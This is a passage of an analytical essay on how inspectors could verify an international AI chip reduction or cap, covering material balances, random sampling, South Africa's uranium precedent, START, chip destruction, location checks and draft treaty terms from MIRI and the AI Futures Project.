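A state can also have innocent reasons for holding records back. Installation logs could reveal which data centres serve the military, and invoices could expose suppliers to sanctions. A rival that sees only missing pages can't tell whether the reason is innocent. Harack and colleagues distinguish cooperative verification, in which a state tries to demonstrate its own compliance, from unilateral methods such as satellite imagery. Handing over records is cooperative, so the state under inspection chooses what the inspectors see.

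Records from other countries are harder for either side to control. Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers' records could help to check Nvidia's output and Huawei's earlier output, but Huawei is moving to Chinese suppliers, partly because of American export controls. The controls may limit how many chips China has but also make those chips harder to verify. Beijing also might not regard a Taiwanese company as neutral.

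### What a material balance can catch

Inspectors can test records against each other even if they don't fully trust any of them. A material balance adds up all the chips that a country made or imported, subtracts those that it exported or scrapped, and compares the result with what inspectors find:

missing = made + imported − exported − scrapped − found

Here is an invented example:

| Entry | Chips | Record |
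|---|---|---|
| Made | 800,000 | Chipmakers' test logs |
| Imported | +400,000 | Customs filings |
| Exported | −100,000 | Customs filings |
| Failed and scrapped | −10,000 | Data centre owners' logs |
| Expected stock | 1,090,000 | |
| Found in data centres | 980,000 | Inspectors' count |
| Found in warehouses | 60,000 | Inspectors' count |
| Missing | 50,000 | |

The missing chips are 4.6% of the expected stock. If they exist and stay hidden, a 90% cut will leave the state with 41% more chips than intended.

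The state might say that the missing chips broke and nobody recorded it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a stock of 1,090,000 would lose about 4,900 chips a year, so 50,000 unrecorded failures would take about ten years. That makes the explanation look weak, especially if the chips are fairly new. But the rate is uncertain because it is based on only about five replacements a year, and commercial data centres may run their chips harder.

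*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a world registry that would use this kind of comparison. Chipmakers would report their production and sales, and inspectors would check the reports against factory logs, customs papers and large users' purchase records. To hide 50,000 chips, a company would have to change all of these records consistently, because inspectors would notice if chips deleted from its sales records still appeared in its test logs.

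A government that controls every record can hide 50,000 chips by subtracting them from the production figures and keeping them out of the inspectors' sight. The balance will show nothing missing, which could mean either that the records are true or that one office prepared them all to match.

A record from outside the country makes such a forgery much harder. Suppose a foreign company's records show that it sold the state 8.8 million stacks of memory, each chip needs eight, and the state declares 1,000,000 chips. If packaging ruins 5% of the chips and their memory, the stacks were enough for 1,045,000 working chips, so 45,000 are missing. But the state can explain the discrepancy away by claiming that packaging ruins 9%, which leaves enough memory for only 1,001,000. Only the state knows the real failure rate, so inspectors would need to see the ruined chips to check the claim.

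### South Africa's uranium

IAEA inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa. The country made a small number of nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then declared its uranium to the IAEA without mentioning the weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete.

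The inspectors tried to reconstruct how much enriched uranium the country had ever made. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a waste stream with less. Enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out. If some is missing, the plant may have made more bomb material than its owner admits.

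In 1992 the balances for both of South Africa's enrichment plants showed discrepancies. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) gives a possible explanation for the older plant, which had made the bomb material. The plant's managers had measured the valuable product properly but had no formal system for checking their measurements of the waste, which they considered almost worthless. The waste was a large part of the balance, so errors in measuring it mattered a great deal.

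The inspectors therefore checked the plant's declared production against its electricity use, equipment running hours and registers of material going in and out. Electricity data were available only from 1980, but many other records went back to the mid-1970s. The rules required operators to keep them for just five years. The records agreed with each other and with the declared production. However, nearly all of them came from South Africa's own Atomic Energy Corporation, which refused to show the shipping documents for some imported uranium in order to protect the suppliers.

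The inspectors reported that they had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. They had also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where their hosts showed them a metal building and described it as a store and workshop. They found no sign of nuclear testing there. Six months later South Africa disclosed its weapons programme, and the IAEA learned that Vastrap had two shafts, dug in the 1970s for nuclear tests. South Africa had never used them, so the 1992 finding about testing was correct, but the inspectors had not discovered what the site was for.

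After the disclosure, the work went much faster. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) counts 22 missions and more than 150 site inspections in less than two years. The inspectors examined thousands of records, including technical reports on how uranium had reacted with the equipment and reduced the plant's output. By September 1993 the discrepancy at the older plant was much smaller, and the inspectors concluded that the plant's declared production of bomb material was consistent with what it could have made.

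The final judgement on completeness took far longer:

| Date | What the IAEA had established |
|---|---|
| November 1991 | Inspections began |
| September 1992 | No evidence of missing material, but the uranium-235 balances did not close |
| September 1993 | Declared bomb material consistent with the older plant's capacity |
| 1995 | The items in the declaration were correct |
| 2010 | All of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or accounted for |

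Kelley (2023), who was an American weapons engineer on the IAEA team, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that verification in South Africa took almost two decades. He adds that the inspectors understood the country's stock of material reasonably well within six months. Part of the later delay was legal, because the IAEA draws this kind of conclusion only for countries that have accepted its broader inspection rules, and South Africa did not accept them until 2002. A rival government might have been satisfied in 1993 or 1995, or it might have insisted on waiting until 2010.

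South Africa was also a fairly easy case. The government cooperated, and the inspectors needed only hundreds of person-days to work through the uranium accounts. Chips have the advantage that inspectors can count them one by one, but there are millions of them and far more companies involved. Inspectors of American or Chinese chips might start with better records than the IAEA had but get less cooperation.

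### Checking records by random sampling

Inspectors don't need to examine a million chips to find out whether a list of a million is broadly accurate. Suppose a share p of the entries are false. The chance that one randomly chosen entry is genuine is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all genuine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the entries are false, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%. A lower rate of false entries requires more checks:

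| Share of entries that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95% chance, the number of checks is roughly 3 divided by p. That number hardly depends on the length of the list, so 59 checks work about as well for ten million chips as for ten thousand.

A state might include false entries so that it could destroy dummies instead of real chips. Suppose it lists 1,000,000 chips, but 50,000 of them are dummies that replace real chips hidden elsewhere. It then scraps 900,000 items, including all the dummies. That leaves it with 100,000 declared chips and 50,000 hidden ones, 50% more than it was meant to keep. A random check of 59 items before the destruction would probably have exposed the fraud.

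That assumes inspectors can recognise a dummy. According to Avellar and Grunewald, American prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the Supermicro case fooled inspectors with replica servers that didn't work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. If inspectors recognise only half the dummies they examine, they need 119 checks instead of 59. They would do better to switch on each sampled chip and have it prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key that modern AI chips contain.

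The sample also has to cover all the sites. Suppose there are 20 equally large data centres and all the dummies are in one of them. Inspectors who examine 59 chips at one randomly chosen site have only a 5% chance of picking the site with the dummies, and they need to visit 19 sites to have a 95% chance. Drawing the 59 chips from the whole list would solve the problem, but the inspectors would still have to travel to about 19 sites. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reducing travel by having officials name random chips, which the owners must send to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours.

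A mismatch may be an honest mistake. If clerks have mistyped 1% of the serial numbers, 59 checks have a 45% chance of finding at least one error, so the parties can't treat every mismatch as a violation. They would need to decide in advance how an owner could explain a mismatch, and how many mismatches would trigger a larger sample.

### Why an honest state cannot prove it has no more chips

A sample drawn from a declaration tests its accuracy but not its completeness, because an unlisted chip cannot be in the sample. To test for omissions, auditors choose items at random from another source, such as a factory's shipping log, and look for them in the declaration. If 5% of the chips in the log are missing from the declaration, 59 checks again have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This tests completeness only for chips that appear in the log, so a state that kept an entire production run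 out of the factory's records would pass.

An honest state can therefore only make its rival less suspicious. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden site, and a search has a 50% chance of finding one if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to 11%. A second independent search that also found nothing would lower it to 6%, and a third to 3%. The estimate never reaches zero, and a rival that doubts the searches were independent should lower it more slowly.

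Iraq's government lost its credibility by deceiving inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War. By 2003 it was cooperating extensively, and Kelley writes that the IAEA thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had any nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. One of his general lessons is that other countries may not accept a successful disarmament.

### How quickly a count goes out of date

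The longer inspectors take, the more new chips arrive. Based on Epoch AI's data, the world's cumulative chip sales were probably growing about 2.5-fold a year by September 2026, slower than the longer-run rate of 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months). China's stock probably grew more slowly, by about 80% in 2026, not counting smuggled chips.

If a stock grows g-fold a year, a count that was perfect t years ago now misses 1 − g⁻ᵗ of the chips:

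| Age of the count | Growing 80% a year | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| One month | 4.8% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| 120 days | 18% | 26% | 32% |
| Six months | 25% | 37% | 45% |

Even at the slowest of these rates, one week is enough to use up the whole 1.1% margin for a 90% cut. The state can avoid this loss by reporting each new delivery, but then its rival has to trust those reports as well.

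The 120-day row matches the deadline in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft agreement, each country would have that long to find its larger groups of AI chips, register them and move them to declared sites. Countries would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, which would help keep the register current. Four months is quick for a national inventory, but a government that believed a rival was close to building a dangerous AI system might not want to wait that long.

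### How long inspections would take

Nobody has carried out a national chip inspection, so any estimate depends on assumptions. China had an estimated 1.86 million H100e at the end of 2025, which corresponds to roughly 3.7 million physical chips for inspectors to count, many of them slow H20s and older Ascends. Suppose China declares them all, spread evenly over 200 sites, and ten teams of five inspectors visit the sites. Each team spends a day travelling to each site and at least one day there. Each inspector can check one chip a minute for eight hours a day.

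| Chips to check | Sites to visit | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 59, chosen at random | about 51 | 10 |
| 299, chosen at random | about 155 | 31 |
| 2,995, chosen at random | 200 | 40 |
| All 3.7 million | 200 | 174 |

Travel takes up half the sampling time. If each check took ten minutes because inspectors had to open the server and test the chip, the sampling times would not change, but a full count would take more than four years. The American stock is several times larger, but the samples would be the same size. Sampling would take longer with more sites, so moving chips to fewer sites first might save time overall.

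Under these assumptions, inspectors could test the accuracy of a Chinese declaration to within 1% in about a month. By then, China's chip stock would have grown by about 5%. By the end of a full count, nearly a quarter of the chips in the country would have arrived after the count began.

These times don't include looking for undeclared sites or working out why the accounts don't balance. The IAEA needed nearly two years to resolve the main discrepancy in South Africa's uranium accounts, even with the government's help. Negotiators in a hurry could get a reliable check of the declared chips but would probably have to accept much weaker evidence about undeclared ones.

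### Will ordinary records survive?

The commenter who thought agencies could count to within 5% expected ordinary records to exist because states would not start hiding chips until quite late. South Africa's secret programme offers some support for this view. It kept detailed production records for years because managers needed them to run the plant and control costs. Chip companies need records for taxes, warranties and repairs, so they are unlikely to stop keeping them just because a treaty might come.

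However, smugglers are already hiding chips, and Huawei generally keeps its output secret. South Africa destroyed most of its classified weapons documents before it disclosed the programme. Inspectors could still compare surviving logbooks with lists of dismantled parts, and the identification numbers matched, but some experimental devices had no dismantling records. Kelley's first lesson for future disarmament is not to destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly.

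Late concealment could also affect a large share of the stock, because so many of the chips are new. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips from the last 12 months make up 60% of it. For China, where estimated growth is 80% a year, they make up 44%. A state that began falsifying its records only a year before an agreement could therefore misstate the origin and location of nearly half its chips. The commenter's argument is much stronger if "late" means the last month, because the affected share for China would then be about 5%.

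### What could be recorded now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists tracking existing chips and the chip supply chain among the tasks governments should start early. It recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Either government can begin this work at home without a treaty.

The United States could require large data centres to keep inventory logs, as it already does for those with special export approval. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which officials could use to choose chips for random checks. They favour giving much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors because the export-control bureau is short of staff. Such auditors would help American officials, but Beijing would probably want its own inspectors or a third country's to repeat some of the checks.

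Companies could also make later changes to their records detectable without revealing the records now. A computer can reduce a file of any size to a short code, called a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if anyone edits the file. Nvidia and Huawei could each publish a hash of their production records every month while keeping the records secret. If their governments later shared the files, the other side could recalculate the hashes and check that nobody had changed the files since. A company could still put false figures in the original file, but it would have to start lying before the negotiations, without knowing which figures inspectors would later compare.

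Inspectors would also need records of chips that no longer work. South Africa's nuclear material balance remained unresolved partly because its managers hadn't thought the waste worth measuring carefully. They also kept no account of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental weapons, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. Chipmakers and data centres may likewise think ruined packages and burnt-out chips aren't worth recording. If they logged the serial numbers and kept the scrap until someone independent had counted it, a state would find it much harder to pass off hidden chips as failures.

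The inspectors' own files need protection too. Kelley reports that the IAEA lost its daily records of the South African inspections in the late 1990s, and that when some of the files turned up in 2008, the agency shredded them.

Baker advises governments to build a limited verification system first and expand it later, as happened with nuclear inspections. Washington and Beijing could start by exchanging records for one older chip model that neither considers sensitive. They would learn how often honestly kept records disagree, which would help them judge which discrepancies to worry about in a crisis.

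## Confirming destruction, holding a cap and writing terms that tolerate error

Once both governments accept a list of chips, the owners have to destroy them or keep them within the cap. Inspectors can confirm destruction with fairly ordinary equipment, but a cap needs monitoring for as long as it lasts. The same 5% counting error does much more damage under some agreement terms than under others.

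### Destroying a chip in front of inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), requires oversight and a certificate for every destroyed chip but leaves the method to a future annex. A workable procedure would probably have four steps.

Inspectors would first identify the chip by matching its serial number to the register and having it prove its identity with its cryptographic key. They would then test that it works and is the declared model by running a set calculation and comparing its speed and memory with the specification. The best time to do this is before anyone removes the chips from the data centre, because thousands can run the test at once. The electricity meter gives a second check. At 1,453 watts each, 10,000 H100s at full speed should draw about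 14.5 megawatts, and if a tenth of them were dead, the meter would show about 13. (A dummy could contain a heater, so the meter can't replace the test.)

The third step is destroying the chips. An owner could replace working chips with dead ones on the way to the shredder, so inspectors would need to seal the containers or stay with them. The IAEA already does this kind of work at nuclear facilities, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

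The machine has to destroy the memory as well as the processor. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limited how many chips Huawei finished in 2025, and 100,000 scrapped 910Cs would contain 800,000 stacks of it. Any stacks the owner could recover in working order could go into new chips. MIRI's draft bans the salvage or resale of parts without permission.

Finally, inspectors would record the chip's serial number, model, test result and date, give each government a copy of the record, and strike the chip from the register so that nobody could claim it twice. If each machine shredded 500 chips an hour for ten hours a day, ten machines would destroy 900,000 chips in 18 days. Removing the chips from their servers might well take longer.

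### Which chips the owner hands in

An owner who must destroy a given number of chips will start with the least powerful ones. China's estimated 3.7 million physical chips at the end of 2025 included about 1.46 million H20s, each worth 0.15 H100e. If China had to destroy half of its chips, or 1.85 million, it could scrap all the H20s and 390,000 of Huawei's older 910Bs, which are worth about 0.4 H100e each. That would remove roughly 370,000 H100e, or 20% of its computing power.

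Dead chips are worse still. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 working chips and 50,000 dead ones in a storeroom, and must destroy 90% of its stock. The result depends on whether the dead chips count in the baseline, toward the quota, or both:

| Rule for dead chips | Chips to destroy | Working chips left |
|---|---|---|
| Count toward the quota but not the baseline | 900,000 | 150,000 |
| Count toward both | 945,000 | 105,000 |
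| Count toward neither | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Count in the baseline but not toward the quota | 945,000 | 55,000 |

The first rule gives a dishonest owner 50% more than the parties intended, and the last takes nearly half of an honest owner's allowance. MIRI's rule that broken chips count as working until their destruction is certified could lead to the result in the last row if inspectors gave no credit for broken chips. The simplest solution is to certify and shred the broken chips before setting the baseline.

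Setting the quota in H100e removes most of the benefit of handing in broken or weak chips. A chip that fails the test counts for nothing, and an H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. China would have to destroy 930,000 H100e to meet a 50% cut, and scrapping every H20 would cover less than a quarter of that.

The owner could still choose which chips to scrap. An H100 and an H200 earn the same credit, so the owner would scrap H100s and keep H200s, which have better memory. It would also scrap worn chips before fresh ones of the same model. Inspectors could prevent both by choosing serial numbers at random within each model. The owner would then destroy half of each model, and the parties wouldn't need to argue over a conversion table. But owners would have to break up working clusters instead of closing their oldest sites.

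### How START handled elimination

The 1991 START treaty is a precedent, and a commenter on Greenblatt's post recommended studying it. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years.

START's elimination rules specified how to destroy each kind of launcher. To eliminate a heavy bomber, a crew cut off the tail and wings and severed the fuselage, then left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. Crews blew up missile silos or dug them out. Chips are far too small for satellites to check, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction in person.

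But START did not require either side to destroy warheads. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and reduced the total mainly by removing launchers, which were easier to count. An H100e rating similarly assigns an agreed amount of computing power to each chip model. A chip treaty has no equivalent of the launcher, however. Data centre buildings are easy to see, but destroying one achieves little if the owner has already moved the chips out.

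Many of the B-52 bombers that the United States cut up under START had already retired. Retired bombers counted toward the American total until they were cut up, and the treaty limited what each side had left to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, so destroying retired bombers did not cheat the Soviet side. If a chip treaty likewise limits the working chips that remain, an owner gains nothing by handing in old ones first.

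### What a cap adds

A state that meets a cap can exceed it the next day by installing new chips. Inspectors therefore have to track chips from the factory to the data centre, approve transfers and make sure that replacements don't add capacity.

Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would start where companies make the memory and processor dies and continue through packaging, testing, sale and installation. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The INF Treaty provides a modest precedent. For thirteen years, it allowed inspectors to watch the gates of designated former missile factories, weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them, but not to go inside the factories. A gate check would catch a missile more easily than a pocket-sized chip, so chip inspectors would probably need access to the production line and its test logs.

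If monitors missed even 1% of sales, they would fail to count 360,000 H100e a year, assuming makers sell three million a month worldwide, as the projection for the third quarter of 2026 suggests.

Replacement rules also have to use the right unit. Suppose a cap allows 1,000,000 physical chips and an owner starts with that many H100s. Each year it replaces 100,000 of them with Blackwells that are 2.5 times as fast. After five years it still has a million chips, but their computing power has risen to 1.75 million H100e. Under a cap in H100e, an owner at the limit would have to hand in 250,000 H100s before it could install 100,000 Blackwells.

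A cap also leaves the factories in place. If 5% of a country's million H100e fail each year, it needs only 50,000 replacements annually, which the world's factories could make in half a day at the projected rate. If the agreement collapsed, a government with access to that output could rebuild very quickly. The draft therefore lets the governing council limit annual production to replacements and modest growth. If monitoring proved impossible, the draft would fall back on banning new AI chips altogether, but someone would still have to check that factories were making only other kinds of chip.

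Any cap also needs a minimum below which chips are not counted. The draft sets this at 16 H100e in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025. It defines H100e by 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI's estimates mostly use 8-bit speed, so negotiators would need to agree on one definition before comparing the draft's limit with those estimates. The draft sets a memory limit too, of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to 16 H100s. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would exceed it even though they count as only 10 H100e. A state keeping 100,000 H100e in lots of 16 would need 6,250 lots, and the draft forbids linking such lots to evade the rule.

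### Location checks by signal delay

Chips could do some of the monitoring by reporting where they are. The method that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers most promising relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

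Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 150 km × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Guangzhou would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and at least 26 over ordinary fibre, where signals travel about two thirds as fast.

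Because an owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, the check can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. A 26-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Guangzhou or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network.

Precision depends mostly on unexplained delay. Each extra millisecond from indirect cables, network equipment or the chip's own signing time adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance. A few milliseconds of delay would explain why early checks were accurate only to within a few hundred miles. Servers closer to the chips would help. If a treaty put one inside each listed data centre and replies took 0.1 milliseconds, the chips would have to be within 15 kilometres of the server, which is precise enough to detect a move to another province.

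IAPS estimates that a software version of the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommends pairing it with a central register of chips. But the checks only work on chips that are switched on. Avellar and Grunewald note that the checks reveal little during shipping and storage, before installation. A chip that doesn't respond might be in a warehouse, broken, or at a secret site whose owner has cut the connection. In a stock of a million chips, a 5% annual failure rate would mean that about 137 permanently stop responding every day, and inspectors would need to see each failed chip to rule out theft.

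An owner who managed to extract a chip's secret key could also leave a device near the server to answer location checks while the chip was used elsewhere. The checks would also miss any chip that was never registered, so they can't show that the register was complete, though they can keep it up to date.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks all the time and inspecting by video or in person when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an owner could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. A treaty would probably still need site visits as the final check, at least for large groups of missing chips.

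### Terms that need a less exact baseline

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 chips, its rival's analysts count 950,000, and the aim is to leave 100,000. The state may have hidden the missing 50,000 chips (5%), or the analysts may have miscounted chips at sites the state openly lists. Good terms should correct a miscount automatically and limit the damage from hidden chips.

| Terms | Left if the state hid the 50,000 | Left if the analysts missed them at listed sites |
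|---|---|---|
| Destroy 855,000 (90% of the estimate) | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Destroy 90% of the chips that inspectors find | 145,000 | 100,000 |
| Destroy 50%, search, then cut to 10%, with 40,000 hidden chips found in between | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Keep no more than 100,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Keep no more than 50,000, to allow for hidden chips | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Destroy 90% and treat any unlisted chip as a violation | 145,000 until inspectors find some | 100,000 |

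The rule in the first row is the worst because it locks in the analysts' mistake even when the owner is honest. Every other rule depends on the chips inspectors see, so a poor estimate does no direct harm. The estimate would still help the rival judge whether the declaration was plausible.

#### Cuts in stages

In the staged version, the state first destroys half of its 950,000 listed chips, leaving 475,000 listed and 50,000 hidden. If searches then find 40,000 of the hidden chips, the listed total rises to 515,000. The second stage cuts that to 103,000, and the 10,000 chips still hidden bring the state's total to 113,000. The excess falls from 45% to 13%.

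If the searches find nothing, the final result is 145,000, the same as if the state had made the whole cut at once. Staging is useful only if the count improves between stages. The hidden chips also rise from 5% to 9.5% of the stock after the first cut, so a count that missed the same chips again would have a larger percentage error. The second stage should therefore depend on how many chips could still be missing from the count, not on a preset date. To keep the final excess within 10% in this example, that number would have to be no more than 6,250.

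Staging does give each government a chance to stop before the cut becomes dangerous. After the first stage, the cheater has only 5% more than intended, which hardly affects the balance. A government that still distrusts the count can refuse the second stage.

MIRI's draft also describes staging by site size. States could declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100e in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. This matches the order in which intelligence agencies could find them. It also resembles the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But the draft warns that staging gives states more opportunity to hide chips. A government could split a large cluster into small ones during the first ten days and gain another month or more. Freezing all transfers on the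 day of signature would reduce that risk if inspectors already had a rough list of sites.

#### An absolute allowance

With an absolute allowance, the parties don't need to know how many chips a state started with. A state allowed 100,000 chips destroys the rest, whether it had 950,000 or 1,050,000. An overestimate can't force an honest state to destroy more chips than it owns, which could happen under a fixed destruction quota. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty similarly limited the tonnage of each navy's warships and listed the ships to be scrapped by name, so nobody had to calculate a percentage of an uncertain fleet.

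Hidden chips do slightly more damage under this rule, because the owner keeps them on top of the full allowance. Negotiators could reduce the allowance by the number of chips they think a state might have hidden. In the example, that would cut it from 100,000 to 50,000. An honest state would lose half of what it was supposed to keep, and would presumably object. With a target of 500,000, an honest state would lose only 10%, so this kind of safety margin is far more acceptable in a shallow reduction.

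The United States and China would also have to agree on an allowance for each country. Equal allowances are easy to write but would require the United States to give up many more chips. Allowances in proportion to the original stocks would require the parties to negotiate the baseline again, although they could settle on a round figure and accept the error.

#### A register of permitted sites

Under a register, each state lists its chips and sites, and any chip found elsewhere is a violation. A government that discovered a hidden data centre could cite the building as evidence of a violation, without showing that the original count was wrong. MIRI's draft would require states to update the register at least every 90 days and get approval before moving chips.

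This makes the 50,000 hidden chips harder to use, though it doesn't remove them. Their owner can't openly repair or replace them, and if 5% fail each year, about 39,000 still work after five years. Inspectors also get repeated chances to find them. If the chance of discovery is 10% each year, independent of other years, the cumulative chance reaches 65% over ten years. That is useful for a long-lasting cap, but it does little to reassure a government that fears its rival could build a dangerous AI system within one year.

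The parties could add a penalty so that hiding chips loses more than it gains on average. Suppose a state gains one chip for each one it hides, and inspectors discover the whole stock with probability p. If they do, the state loses the hidden chips and k permitted chips for each of them. Hiding then pays on average only if

(1 − p) > pk

With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed four permitted chips for every hidden one to deter hiding. But a state that is allowed to keep 100,000 chips and hides 50,000 has only two permitted chips to lose for each hidden one. A penalty in chips would then deter it only if the chance of discovery were above one third. After a deep cut, states would have too few chips left for this penalty to work well, so other penalties, such as sanctions, would be needed.

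A strict register also needs some tolerance for honest mistakes. A university might forget a server in a basement, or a company might discover chips it acquired with another business. A penalty-free period for late declarations would probably bring many of these chips onto the register. The period should end on a fixed date, since otherwise a state caught with hidden chips could always say it was about to declare them.

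### MIRI's draft: monitor the chips or switch them off

The MIRI draft combines a register of chips with limits on their use. States would move all clusters above 16 H100e into declared sites, where inspectors would check that nobody was training large models. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that those chips stayed off.

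Simple methods can allow some uses of chips and block others. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could therefore replace a cluster's fast network cables with slow ones, leaving it able to serve customers but poorly suited to training. New algorithms might weaken this method, which is one reason the draft restricts research too.

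If 5% of a stock of a million chips escaped the register, 950,000 would be under supervision and 50,000 would not. Destroying 90% of the registered chips would leave 145,000 in total, more than a third of them hidden. The number of hidden chips is 50,000 in both cases, and the draft argues that the danger depends on this number, not on their share of the total.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit, or roughly 11,700 chip-days. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would reach it in 12 days, and 50,000 would reach it in less than six hours. The limit is deliberately cautious, slightly below the computation used to train some of the leading models of August 2025, so crossing it would not in itself produce superintelligence. But the limit can't be enforced with a register that misses 5% of a large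 stock.

The draft's backers also accept the risk that a government could expel the inspectors and use the supervised chips as it wished almost at once. They suggest that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and their supply chain were dismantled instead. They still prefer supervision because they think tracking is feasible and the longer delay isn't clearly worth giving up all AI chips. That judgement depends heavily on how quickly other countries could respond to a breakout.

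### Plan A: audited sites and a small hidden project

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on a register, but it lets the supervised stock keep growing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, explains that auditors in the chip factories would check that every new chip went to a "whitesite", a data centre that both governments may audit. Plan A would also place each side's newest computers on territory that the other could reach, so a government that broke the deal would risk losing them.

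Plan A doesn't assume that this catches everything. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million, or 0.5% of the roughly 100 million used for AI research and development. The team's supporting analysis estimates that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate, before allowing for later detection, is about 1.5 million H100e, three times the figure in the scenario.

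The same 500,000 H100e would look very different after a deep cut:

| What the world does with its declared chips in 2029 | Declared H100e | Declared H100e for each hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them under audit (Plan A) | about 200 million | 400 |
| Destroys 90% | about 20 million | 40 |
| Destroys 99% | about 2 million | 4 |

If safety depends on the supervised projects staying far ahead of any hidden one, Plan A tolerates a counting error much better than a deep cut does. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team calculated a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's view is closer to the idea that any sufficiently large hidden project is dangerous no matter what everyone else has, in which case all three rows are equally bad.

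Better algorithms could undermine the ten-year estimate. MIRI's draft cites research suggesting that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years and the hidden project got every improvement, its 500,000 H100e could do what about 120 million could do at the start. Plan A is meant to avoid this by slowing research on algorithms and getting most of its progress from additional chips, because ideas can leak to a hidden project more easily than hardware.

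Governments could quickly redirect the additional chips if the deal broke down, which is why the researcher Tom Davidson has called them "dry tinder". A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a variant, in effect a chip cap, that would tightly restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue more slowly. The commenter thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, though it would reduce the lead of the supervised projects over a hidden one.

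### Destroying useful chips

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post objected to the comparison with START because even an old AI chip can do useful civilian work, which is lost if the chip is destroyed. Surplus warheads have no economic use, except that their uranium can be diluted and used in power stations. Someone replied that this difference is worth remembering but doesn't make the comparison a bad one, since people who know nothing about START can still learn from it.

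A 90% cut would leave the biggest American owners with about 1.57 million H100e. That is a quarter of what the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, and search engines, advertisers and other businesses would need chips too. MIRI's draft notes that the American government could take private chips for public purposes under the Fifth Amendment if it paid for them. Replacing the destroyed 14.1 million H100e would cost about $210 billion at $15,000 each, roughly the price of that much computing power in a Blackwell. Compensation could be much lower, because many of the chips are used or are cheaper Google TPUs.

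Greenblatt's argument that destruction is easier to verify is strongest if the governments have only weeks to act and can't yet check what the chips are doing. It is weaker if they have a year or two to develop better monitoring.

Switching chips off is a reversible way to gain that time. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the racks and watch the meters. Turning off 900,000 H100s would cut electricity use by about 1.3 gigawatts, a drop that would be hard to fake. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that chips with ideal built-in monitoring are two to five years away. Its drafters hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if inspectors had already tracked them. Owners could then use the chips again for permitted tasks.

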